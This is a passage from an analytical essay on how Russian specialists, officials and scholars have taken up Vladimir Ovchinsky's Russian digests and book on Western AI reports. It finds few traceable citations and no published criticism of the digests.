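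This proves that two specialists used the book, but it doesn't show that Ovchinsky brought them Western ideas, which they took directly from Western reports. They cite the 2018 report by page on the danger that terrorists could turn commercial drones and self-driving vehicles into weapons, and a CNAS report from the same year on how bots can push a subject up the public agenda. People expect Ovchinsky to have introduced these publications to Russia, but these two readers of his didn't rely on him for them. Larina and Ovchinsky may have found the idea of synthetic products in a Western text, in which case they did pass on a Western idea, but we can't tell from the citation alone.

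The book has probably been cited more than once. Russian criminologists write regularly about AI and data, as in Sudakova's *Теория и методология больших данных* (2025) ("Theory and methodology of big data"), and a systematic search of their journals might well turn up more citations. References to the digests are less likely, because a scholar who wants a New York Times story can cite the newspaper.

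Although Ovchinsky is a retired police general, brief searches have found no police course that assigns his digests. They have also found no official who refers to the digests and no outlet that has republished them. Life.ru repeated his remarks about AI in September, but those concerned a Soviet project, not anything he had translated. When the Interior Ministry's management academy held a conference on information security on 4 June 2026, American military AI projects were covered not by Ovchinsky but by Alexander Zatsarinny, a computer scientist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, in *Научно-практические аспекты внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в сфере безопасности* (2026) ("Scientific and practical aspects of introducing AI in the field of security").

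Better proof would be a Russian text that cites one of his digests for a Western finding or repeats one of his mistakes. For example, if a Russian official called the OpenAI incident a "stumbling block" for regulation, that would suggest the phrase came from Ovchinsky's article of 9 September, or from whatever translation he had used for it.

No published criticism or praise of the digests has come to light either. The closest is a general complaint by Bazarkina and Pashentsev that the media are full of sensational stories that prevent a proper understanding of AI threats. Pashentsev goes further in his 2024 report, where he treats deliberately distorted accounts of AI as a threat to psychological security in themselves. One example is the story that robots will soon take every job and rule over people. He does not accuse Ovchinsky of such distortion, and the accusation would be hard to support,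 since the most alarming claims in the digests mostly come from the AI companies and the newspapers that report on them.
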